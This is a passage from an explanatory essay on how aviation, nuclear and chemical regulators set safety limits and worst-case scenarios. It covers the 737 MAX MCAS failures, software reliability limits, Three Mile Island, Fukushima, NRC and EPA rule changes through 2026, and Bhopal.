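The design would break the rule even if leaks were far rarer, because the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. To find common causes of failure, analysts search each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also consider outside events, such as bird strikes, and mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect both channels. Defence in depth, the use of successive safeguards, also depends on the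 safeguards being independent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

These checks work only if someone has rated the severity correctly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

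Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and as hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. The major rating allowed a probability 10,000 times higher than a catastrophic rating would have. The ban on single failures, which would have ruled out reliance on one sensor without any calculation, did not apply because it covers only catastrophic conditions.

The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off several alerts, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities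 Technical Review, found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the documents submitted for certification.

A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, which should have prompted it to question the hazard rating again. Indonesian investigators also found causes beyond the design, including a miscalibrated replacement sensor and failures in maintenance and crew performance.

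Engineers could respond by rating every failure as if the pilots did nothing. This would have caught MCAS, but it would also classify many ordinary faults as catastrophic, including ones that pilots train for and handle routinely. Engineers have to assume that the crew will handle some failures correctly, and it is hard to decide how much evidence they need before assuming this.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The Act also instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the agency did so in the 2024 circular. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should now verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can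 reasonably be expected to act in time. It should also consider what happens if they act late or not at all, and should not use the crew as a substitute for proper system design.

This is better, but it still allows a similar mistake. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, an analyst may still assume that the crew will succeed. The MAX was only one influence on the 2024 changes. The limits on hidden failures came largely from a working group that had finished its work in 2010. The guidance on justifying assumptions about new technology answered an NTSB recommendation from 2014, four years before the first MAX crash.

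### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even that much testing would not be enough, because a system that fails once per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running for a billion hours without failing. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than the limit, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

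For simple hardware, a fault tree lets engineers estimate the probability of losing both channels without having to observe such a loss. They first show that each channel fails at most once in 100,000 hours. This takes about 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, or four months with 100 channels running on test benches. They can then multiply the two probabilities, provided that the failures are independent.

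Two channels that run the same program don't fail independently, because an error in the program can make both fail on the same input. The manufacturer could have two teams write different programs, but the teams may make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, students separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

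In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that engineers could not measure software reliability at the levels aviation demands. Testing would take far too long, and models that extrapolate from the errors found so far do not solve the problem. Using separately written versions of a program does not solve it either, because engineers would have to assume that the versions fail independently, and confirming this would take as much testing as measuring the whole system.

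Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about even. Under the same assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another billion failure-free hours is about 1 in 100,000. Other evidence, such as the quality of the design process, can justify more confidence, but they did not think it could justify claiming a failure rate anywhere close to 10^-9 per hour for complex software.

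The FAA had already accepted part of this argument. In 1988 it said it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remained after testing, so it left software out of the circular's usual methods. It uses development assurance instead, which means controlling and checking how people build a system. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more severe the possible consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this work must be. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, a program whose failure could be catastrophic must satisfy up to 71 objectives, compared with 26 for one whose failure would be minor.

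Development assurance gives good reasons to expect fewer errors, but it does not produce a failure rate. An analyst who enters a failure probability for software in a fault tree because the programmers followed the standard has made that number up. If engineers underrate the severity of a function's failure, they also check its software less thoroughly. Software can also meet all its requirements when the requirements themselves are dangerous, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did.

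The 10^-9 limit is still useful even when nobody can verify the final figure, because the calculation can show that one design is much worse than another or that a backup needs more frequent checks. When manufacturers lack good data about a new system and the missing data matter to the result, the FAA expects them to make the analysis or the design more conservative. They may be able to relax the added conservatism once the system has a record in service.

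### Machine learning

Machine learning makes development assurance harder to apply. In conventional software, an inspector can trace a line of code to the requirement it is meant to satisfy. A neural network learns much of its behaviour from training examples, and no single number inside it corresponds to a requirement. Inspectors therefore also have to examine the training data and ask how the network will behave in conditions the data do not cover.

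The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service. The second kind is harder to certify because its behaviour could change after approval. The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, so regulators can gain experience with lower-risk uses first.

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness in aviation and opened it for comment into early 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Neither agency has proposed a looser limit for machine learning, so a trained component whose failure would be catastrophic must still meet the same standard as any other component.

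A manufacturer can rely less on the network by adding a conventional monitor that rejects dangerous outputs. If the network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours, the monitor could miss no more than one in a million of them to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. It would also have to fail independently of the network and be able to detect a dangerous output. Detecting a command to bank too steeply is fairly easy, because a simple program can compare the command with a fixed limit. Detecting an error by a network that identifies runways in camera images is much harder, because the monitor would need another reliable way to locate the runway.

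## Nuclear reactors and the design-basis accident

Nuclear regulators began by choosing a few severe accidents and requiring every plant to withstand them. For years they made little attempt to calculate how likely those accidents were, whereas aviation authorities limit the probability of any failure that could destroy an aircraft. The three worst accidents at civilian nuclear power stations, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, all went beyond what the designers had planned for.

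### The maximum credible accident

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. One that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces roughly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and 15 megawatts a day later. Without cooling, the water around the fuel boils away and the fuel melts, releasing radioactive gases and particles.

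American regulators first relied on distance to protect the public. In 1950 advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the predecessor of today's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed an empty zone around each reactor with a radius of

R = 0.01 × √P

where R is in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, the radius would be about 17 miles and the zone would cover more than 900 square miles. No utility could buy that much land near a city. Companies instead offered to put their reactors inside containments, which are strong, nearly airtight buildings, and the AEC had to decide how much distance a containment could replace.

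The staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) imagined the worst accident they found believable, the "maximum credible accident". According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the siting rules treated this as a core meltdown that released a specified amount of radioactive material. Under the AEC's 1962 guidance, an applicant assumed that all of the core's radioactive noble gases, half its iodine and 1% of its solids entered the containment. The applicant then calculated how much would leak out and the dose to a person standing at the site boundary for two hours. The whole-body dose could not exceed 25 rem (250 millisieverts), which is too little to make most people ill.

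This calculation assumed that the containment would stay intact. The assumption was plausible for the small early reactors, but in the mid-1960s utilities ordered much larger ones. The AEC's advisers realised that a molten core might produce enough heat and gas to break the building open, so one event could destroy both the fuel and the last barrier around it. Engineers therefore had to prevent the core from melting.

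The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used two different worst cases. It assumed a meltdown when judging a reactor's site, but it judged the reactor's systems against design-basis accidents, such as a break in a cooling pipe or a sudden rise in power, which those systems had to be able to stop. Nobody had to show what would happen if the cooling failed and the molten core then broke the containment.

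### How a plant passes the test

The best-known design-basis accident is a complete break in the largest cooling pipe, with water pouring out of both ends. Engineers assume that the plant also loses its outside electricity and, under the single-failure criterion, that the most important piece of emergency equipment fails. In the traditional calculation, they add 2% to the reactor's power and 20% to the standard estimate of its decay heat.

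Engineers then calculate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel will get. American rules set a limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. The plant passes if the tubes stay below this temperature and the plant meets related limits on damage and radiation doses.

Suppose a plant needs 100 litres of emergency water a second and has four pumps that supply 50 litres a second each. One pump feeds the broken pipe, so its water spills onto the floor. The test assumes that another pump fails. The other two deliver exactly 100 litres a second, so the plant passes. With only three pumps it would fail, however reliable they were.

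An inspector can check this reasoning without knowing the probability of a broken pipe, which was a great advantage when the industry had almost no operating experience. The cautious assumptions also leave a margin for error. But the calculation does not cover two pumps failing from separate faults, or operators switching off a working pump.

### Five levels of defence

Designers protect against such gaps with defence in depth. In 1996 safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, set out five levels.

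| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, careful construction and operation |
| 2 | Catch faults before they become accidents | Control and protection systems, inspections |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency cooling, containment, emergency procedures |
| 4 | Limit the damage from accidents beyond the design basis | Extra equipment and plans for a damaged core |
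| 5 | Protect people from a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, iodine tablets |

If a pump's bearing wears out despite good maintenance, a vibration alarm should prompt the crew to stop the pump. If the pump breaks and the core loses water, the emergency cooling system takes over. Plant staff need the fourth level of protection only if that system is inadequate, and the authorities need the fifth only if the staff cannot keep the radioactive material inside the plant.

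A plant could pass every design-basis test with the first three levels alone. The last two are there in case the designers chose the wrong accidents or the safety equipment does not work as planned. They add little protection if the event that disables the emergency cooling also stops workers from connecting spare pumps or blocks the evacuation routes.

### The Reactor Safety Study

A regulator cannot use design-basis analysis to determine how much risk remains. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to calculate that risk using probabilistic risk assessment. According to the National Research Council, this method covers a great many accident sequences and gives each a probability, whereas design-basis analysis follows one chosen accident from start to finish.

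Rasmussen's team studied two reactors, at the Surry plant in Virginia and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. They began with an event such as a broken pipe and drew a tree that branched at each safeguard, depending on whether it worked. They estimated the probability of each branch using fault trees like the ones in aircraft certification. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the probability of that sequence, and adding up the results for all paths that ended in a melted core gave the total probability of a meltdown.

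The team put the yearly chance of the largest kind of pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 and of a small one at about 1 in 1,000. If emergency cooling failed 1 time in 100 after either kind of break (an invented figure), large breaks would melt a core once in a million years and small breaks once in 100,000 years, or ten times as often, even though the designers had concentrated on large breaks. The team did find that small breaks, ordinary disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than the largest pipe break.

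The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none in the short term, because the containment would hold back much of the radioactive material or the weather would be favourable. For 100 reactors together, the team calculated a 1 in 1 million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The NRC put the meteorite comparison in the summary, where the public was most likely to see it.

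The team claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five in either direction, which would put the chance of a meltdown between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group criticised the study's thin data, some of its statistics and its treatment of failures with a common cause. It still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

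Later accidents are a weak test of Rasmussen's estimate that a reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown each year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) counts three severe accidents at civilian plants and two major releases of radiation, or about one release per 7,500 reactor-years, which implies a total of roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of meltdowns over that period would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. But his estimate was for two American plants, and he had not studied a Soviet reactor without a containment or a Japanese plant on a coast exposed to tsunamis. The record is therefore stronger evidence against applying his figure worldwide than against the figure for those two plants.

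### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, a small fault melted about half the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Early that morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open.

A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. It was still open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps had started automatically and could have kept the core covered, but the operators cut back their flow because a water-level gauge suggested that the system was too full, and they had been trained to avoid overfilling it.

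President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough that the event would have remained minor if people had not made mistakes. It also found that the operators were poorly trained, their procedures were confusing and their control room was badly designed, so it did not put all the blame on them.

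The Kemeny Commission traced part of the problem to worst-case planning. Regulators and companies had studied at length what they considered the worst equipment failure, the break of a huge pipe, and had come to believe that if they could control it, they need not worry much about lesser accidents. But a large break develops so fast that machines have to respond automatically, while a smaller leak can develop over hours, and its outcome may depend on what people do. The commission recommended much more study of combinations of small failures because they happen far more often than huge accidents.

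A plant that survives the largest break may not survive a smaller one. It has enough water for both, but in a small leak the pressure can stay too high for the largest emergency pumps to push water in. The instruments can also give misleading readings for much longer. A designer can rely on the worst case to cover milder ones only after checking that the milder ones are not harder to handle in any way.

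The same type of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency flow. They avoided damage because they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at low power. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but it had not done so before the Pennsylvania accident.

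Planning for the large break still helped at Three Mile Island. The containment, which engineers had built to withstand such a break, survived a hydrogen burn and held nearly all the radioactive material. The Kemeny Commission expected so few extra cancers, if any, that nobody would be able to detect them. The large pipe break deserved attention, but engineers had given it too large a share.

Afterwards, American plants rewrote their emergency procedures. Operators could now respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure or too little cooling, without first identifying which accident was happening.

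### The NRC's safety goals

In 1986 the NRC published goals for how much risk the public should bear from nuclear plants. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed quickly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

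About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first goal allows a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2 million. About 1 in 500 died of cancer each year, so the second allows 1 in 500,000. Analysts found these limits hard to apply, because the risk to people near a plant depends on the weather, the local population and the speed of an evacuation. The NRC therefore also uses guidelines of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the core, and 1 in 100,000 for a large release that begins before people nearby can evacuate.

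If 100 reactors each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be about 33%. The public might find that high, although the containment would probably prevent a large release of radioactive material in most cases.

The goals guide the NRC's decisions but are not limits that each plant must prove it meets. In a 1995 policy the agency called for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment alongside the older rules, both to support new requirements and to remove needlessly cautious ones. According to the National Research Council, progress was slow.

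### Fukushima

The design basis of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's north-east coast, was much too mild. Its original design tsunami was 3.1 metres high, the height of a wave that reached the Fukushima coast after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), put the seawater pumps 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres. In 2002 it voluntarily raised the design tsunami to 5.7 metres, but the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither reviewed the new analysis nor updated the licence.

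On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami towards the plant. Computer reconstructions put the wave at 13.1 metres just before it reached land, more than twice the revised design height. Water ran up the slope to 14 or 15 metres above sea level in many areas and to more than 17 in a few.

The Carnegie Endowment describes several warnings that TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, did not act on. In the decade before the disaster, researchers had found layers of sediment showing that huge tsunamis had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. In 2008 TEPCO ran preliminary simulations of a repeat of the 869 earthquake, which reportedly showed water reaching more than 15 metres above sea level. TEPCO doubted the results and planned to check them with the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, but apparently never did. It told NISA about the results on 7 March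 2011, four days before the disaster.

A wave that comes once in a thousand years has about a 4% chance of arriving during a plant's 40-year life. If such a wave always damaged the core, it alone would exceed the NRC's guideline of 1 in 10,000 a year by a factor of ten. International guidance already advised protection against natural events that might occur only once in ten thousand years. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who led the Japanese parliament's investigation, told the National Research Council's committee that the main difficulty is recognising events that aren't rare, rather than estimating rare ones.

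Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Seismologists had estimated a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 in the area within 30 years, but the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck surprised them. The Carnegie Endowment therefore claims only that better practice might have made it possible to predict the scale of the disaster. Its argument that TEPCO could have limited the damage is stronger, because limiting the damage did not require predicting the exact height of the wave.

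The tsunami also disabled safeguards that were supposed to back each other up. The earthquake had already cut all six outside power lines. The flood then knocked out 11 of the 12 emergency diesel generators, swamped the batteries of Units 1 and 2, and damaged the switchgear needed to connect a replacement supply. It also destroyed the seawater pumps, so the plant could not have released the reactors' heat into the sea even if power had returned. Multiplying the generators' individual failure rates would not have given the probability of losing so many at once, because the failures had a common cause.

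At Unit 1, a safety feature apparently made the accident worse. When the control circuits lost battery power, they signalled valves in an emergency cooling system to close. The valve motors still had enough power to close them, and the cooling stopped. In Unit 2 the motors lost power first, so the valves on a similar system stayed open and cooling continued for about 70 hours. Small variations in timing, which nobody had planned for, caused the different outcomes.

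The operators had no working instruments for much of the first few hours. They powered some instruments with batteries taken from cars, and worked in darkness among debris and high radiation. The emergency headquarters outside the plant was so poorly prepared that it had to move. A single natural disaster had therefore weakened the third, fourth and fifth levels of defence, which are the emergency systems, the improvised response and the protection of the public.

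The NRC's *A comparison of U.S. and Japanese regulatory requirements* (2013) found that Japanese rules at the time of the Fukushima accident apparently did not cover the complete loss of alternating-current power, and that Japan apparently had no official guidance on tsunamis. Japanese regulators and companies had publicly held that a severe accident could not occur from an engineering viewpoint. The NRC staff cautioned, however, that American rules might not have prevented the accident either.

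The same tsunami did much less damage to Tokai-2, a plant about 100 miles to the south. Its owner had built a wall to protect two pits that held seawater pumps, but had sealed the gaps around the pipes in only one of the pits. Water entered the unsealed pit and disabled the cooling for one diesel generator, but the sealed pit stayed dry and the other two generators kept working. At Fukushima, watertight rooms or generators on higher ground could have similarly protected the backup power.

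The accident also showed how much the NRC's safety goals leave out. More than 300,000 people had to leave their homes, but the accident hardly counts under the first goal because radiation killed nobody quickly. NRC staff later considered filtered vents, which would reduce the radioactive material escaping from reactors of the same general type. They calculated that the vents would cost more than their benefits were worth, but recommended them anyway after weighing factors they had not expressed in money. The National Research Council found that the likely cost of the Fukushima accident was about 33 times what the staff had assumed for an accident at Peach Bottom. The two sites differ, but an error of even a fraction of that size could reverse the staff's result.

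### Planning for the loss of power, whatever the cause

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered new inspections and flood studies, and it also ordered plants to prepare for accidents beyond their design basis. According to the NRC's *Section 7. Fukushima Issues*, the agency turned these orders into a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155, in August 2019.

The rule requires operators to prepare for a natural event that cuts off all alternating current and the normal means of releasing heat into a river, lake or sea. They must have equipment and trained staff to keep or restore cooling of the reactor and the used fuel, and to protect the containment. A separate part of the rule requires plans for explosions or fires that destroy a large area of the plant. American companies meet the first requirement largely with portable pumps and generators, which they store at the plants and at two regional depots.

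Operators start their planning from the loss of power, which could come from a flood, an ice storm or an event that nobody has thought of, so they do not have to show that a particular tsunami is possible. This approach is similar to the symptom-based procedures that followed Three Mile Island, and it removes much of the need to predict which accident will happen.

Some guessing is still necessary. The National Research Council noted in 2014 that the basic strategy for Peach Bottom assumed the plant's batteries would survive, although the flood had destroyed the batteries in two of Fukushima's units. Radiation could also keep workers away from where they need to connect the portable equipment. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove from their staff's draft a provision that would have required protection against newly recalculated floods and earthquakes.

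### Every design basis is a cut-off

If TEPCO had built for a 10-metre tsunami, the 13-metre wave would still have been too high. A plant built for a 15-metre wave might one day be hit by one of 20 metres. Raising the limit makes an accident beyond it less likely, but engineers still have to plan for one.

An event slightly beyond a plant's design basis often does no harm. The Carnegie Endowment lists several floods and earthquakes that exceeded a plant's design basis between 1999 and 2011, in France, India, Japan and the United States, and the operators shut down every running reactor safely. A building can usually withstand somewhat more shaking than it was designed for. A slightly higher flood can do much more damage, because a generator that is dry at 10 metres may be under water at 11. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. Because of it, the margin between the design limit and the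 level at which equipment fails matters as much as the limit itself.

The National Research Council concluded that accidents beyond the design basis account for most of the risk of core damage, and that the traditional approach is clearly inadequate for preventing meltdowns. The first conclusion does not by itself show that the risk is large. If a plant reliably withstands every design-basis accident, all its remaining risk must come from other accidents, even if that risk is tiny. To tell whether it is tiny, regulators need to estimate how often those accidents occur. But the Council also warned that risk assessments cover only hazards the analysts have recognised, and that using them mechanically can displace judgement.

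### The American rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, including new thresholds to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Regulators were already using the word "credible" more than sixty years ago, in the term "maximum credible accident", but they now want to define it with numbers.

The NRC had already been developing an optional licensing route, Part 53, which it finalised in March 2026. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), risk assessment is central to safety decisions under Part 53, but mostly a supplement under the older routes. The NRC (2026) sorts accident sequences under Part 53 into anticipated, unlikely and very unlikely. Part 53 keeps defence in depth, and the definition reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that tracks regulations, still forbids exclusive reliance on any one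 layer, "no matter how robust".

In April 2026 the NRC set a rule to expire after a year unless the agency extends it (NRC, *The Sunset Rule*, 2026). The rule makes designers of new reactors assess the deliberate crash of a large airliner. The NRC argues that secure cockpits have made such an attack less likely and that another rule, 10 CFR 50.155, already requires plans for the resulting fires and explosions. Critics replied that those plans deal with damage after a crash, while the airliner rule makes designers reduce it beforehand. The NRC partly agreed, but said the airliner rule had never been necessary for adequate protection. The critics have a good point about new reactors, since a thicker wall is much cheaper to add before construction.

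A broader change is still only a proposal. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, published in July 2026, would add general definitions of events within and beyond the design basis. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency wants these definitions because the choice of design-basis events determines which equipment needs the strictest treatment. The proposal would also let companies build reactors in more populated areas if a comparison of risks and benefits to society justified it, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

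Under the new definitions, according to slides the NRC presented in August, how an applicant had to analyse an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or an earthquake, would depend on the event's frequency. Applicants would still have to use the traditional cautious methods for design-basis events. For rarer events, they could use realistic assumptions and treat all equipment as working unless the event itself disabled it, but they would have to examine uncertainties and cliff-edge effects. The rarest events would receive no regulatory treatment unless another rule already required it.

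This would make the cut-off explicit, and it could stop companies from spending money on accidents that are hardly possible. Excessive caution can also harm health if it leads a country to close reactors and burn coal instead. But the method depends on knowing how often the initiating event occurs, which TEPCO got wrong. Even a correct frequency would not have been enough to reveal the danger at Three Mile Island, where a common disturbance became serious because a valve stuck and operators misread it.

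The comment period closed on 31 August, and the NRC expects to publish a final rule in December 2026 at the earliest. By early October it had finalised a narrower rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. The agency says the narrower rule does not change the underlying safety requirements, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The rule on accidents beyond the design basis, 50.155, remains in force.

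## Chemical plants, worst-case releases and layers of protection

If the NRC adopts its July 2026 proposal, the frequency of an accident will determine how cautiously a company has to analyse it. By contrast, when owners of American chemical plants work out the worst toxic leak or explosion they could cause, they have to ignore how likely it is.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up the Risk Management Program in 1996 for sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. Unless a site qualifies for the program's least strict requirements, its owner must describe both a worst-case release and a more likely alternative. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis*, a chapter of guidance for companies, gives the assumptions for each.

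### The worst case and the alternative

| Assumption | Worst case | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amount released | Everything in the largest single vessel or pipe | Any reasonable amount |
| Duration, for most toxic gases | 10 minutes | As long as it would take to stop the leak |
| Weather | Nearly still, stable air, and the hottest day in three years | Typical for the site |
| Height | Ground level | Whatever suits the accident |
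| Safeguards that count | Passive ones, such as walls around a tank | Also active ones, such as shut-off valves, if they would survive the accident |
| Probability | Ignored | Higher than the worst case, but without any calculation |

For a toxic substance, the company calculates how far the cloud travels before it thins to a level that nearly everyone could breathe for half an hour to an hour without serious harm. For a flammable substance, the worst case is that a cloud of vapour explodes, and the company calculates how far away the blast could shatter windows and damage houses.

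The version for warehouses, EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), gives figures for sulphur dioxide in 150-pound cylinders. In the worst case, one cylinder empties in 10 minutes, and at a rural site the gas stays above the limit up to 0.7 miles away. In typical weather, that distance falls to 0.4 miles for the same leak.

EPA uses the worst-case release mainly to screen chemical processes. According to its *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed and documented*, a process can qualify for the lightest of three sets of requirements only if its worst-case release would not affect any place where the public might be. For other processes, the calculation shows which neighbourhoods a release could reach. Operators do not have to show that the plant could withstand the release, whereas a nuclear reactor must withstand its design-basis accidents.

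The alternative scenario is more useful to firefighters and neighbours, who need to know what they might actually face, such as a split hose, a leaking joint or an overfilled tank. The EPA tells owners to consider their own accidents from the past five years and any failures identified in their hazard reviews.

Leaving probability out of the worst case stops an owner from arguing that a serious accident is too unlikely to discuss. It also means that a careful company and a careless one report the same worst case if they have the same tanks. The EPA warns that the worst-case distance does not mark a zone where people would probably be in danger, and that results beyond about 10 kilometres are particularly uncertain.

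An accident can be worse than the official worst case. A warehouse might hold 100 to 200 cylinders of sulphur dioxide, but under the rule its worst case is a release from only one. If a forklift punctures two of them, the gas reaches 0.6 miles even in typical weather. The EPA admits that plausible alternative scenarios could be larger than a warehouse's official worst case, and that a spill from one container is among the more probable accidents there. Owners also don't have to consider toxic smoke, although a fire may be the most damaging accident at many warehouses.

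An explosion at one large tank can also set off others. In November 1984, fire spread among tanks of liquefied petroleum gas at a depot outside Mexico City. The tanks exploded one after another, killing about 500 people. An analyst who considered only the largest tank would have missed most of that disaster.

Publishing these scenarios could help someone plan an attack. Congress restricted public access to them in 1999, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

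### Inherent safety and Bhopal

Because alarms and shut-off valves do not count, an owner who wants a smaller worst case has to change the plant itself, for example by storing less of the dangerous substance. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz had recommended much the same approach since the 1970s, calling it inherent safety. He titled a 1978 article *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. Engineers who follow his approach try to keep less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes. They add alarms and valves to control the remaining danger.

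Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary stored methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid used to make an insecticide, at its pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of the chemical. The water started a reaction that heated the liquid, and most of it escaped as gas over the city while people slept. Later counts of the dead are well above the earlier estimate of 3,000.

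The factory had a refrigeration system to keep the liquid cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. Managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, the flare was out of service, and the scrubber could not have coped with so much gas. Union Carbide blamed sabotage for the water, while others blamed careless cleaning of the pipes. Kletz's point holds either way, because methyl isocyanate was only an intermediate, and the company stored tonnes of it for convenience when it had no need to.

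Chemists could have made the same insecticide without producing methyl isocyanate by combining the same raw materials in a different order. That route still requires phosgene, which is also very toxic. Another option was to make methyl isocyanate and use it immediately. DuPont later did this at a plant in La Porte, Texas, but in 2014 a leak of a different toxic gas, methyl mercaptan, killed four workers there. Removing one hazard leaves the others, and a substitute can introduce a new one. When refrigerator makers replaced toxic ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, they made kitchens safer but damaged the ozone layer.

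A company can also improve its official worst case without making its plant much safer. For an explosion, the EPA lets companies estimate the distance D in miles from the quantity Q in pounds:

D = k × Q^(1/3)

For propane, k is 0.008, so a 40,000-pound tank gives a distance of 0.27 miles and a 5,000-pound tank gives half that. Replacing the large tank with eight small ones would therefore halve the official distance and cut the area within it by three-quarters. But the site would hold just as much propane, with eight tanks that could leak instead of one. If the tanks stood close together, a fire or explosion at one could spread to the others, as happened in the Mexico City disaster. Kletz advised storing less in total.

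American regulators have argued for a decade about whether to make companies look for such changes. A 2024 rule requires oil refineries and chemical manufacturers in the strictest category to evaluate safer technologies, and requires some of them to adopt at least one practicable protective measure. Companies have until May 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq. In March 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the rule, and in February 2026 it published the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to cut the rule back. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) reports that only new processes would need the evaluation, because the EPA thinks companies can do it best while still designing a process.

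The EPA is right that changes are cheapest at the design stage, but many dangerous plants already exist and will run for decades. Some improvements, such as storing less of a hazardous chemical, do not require a new plant. The EPA's timetable called for a final rule in late 2026, and in August Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the rule changes as a proposal. The dispute is mostly about what companies must do to prevent accidents, and much less about how they calculate the two scenarios.

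The EPA has a separate rule on worst-case discharges of hazardous substances into water. In October 2026 it extended the deadline for companies to submit their response plans by three years, to June 2030, according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026).

### Counting layers of protection

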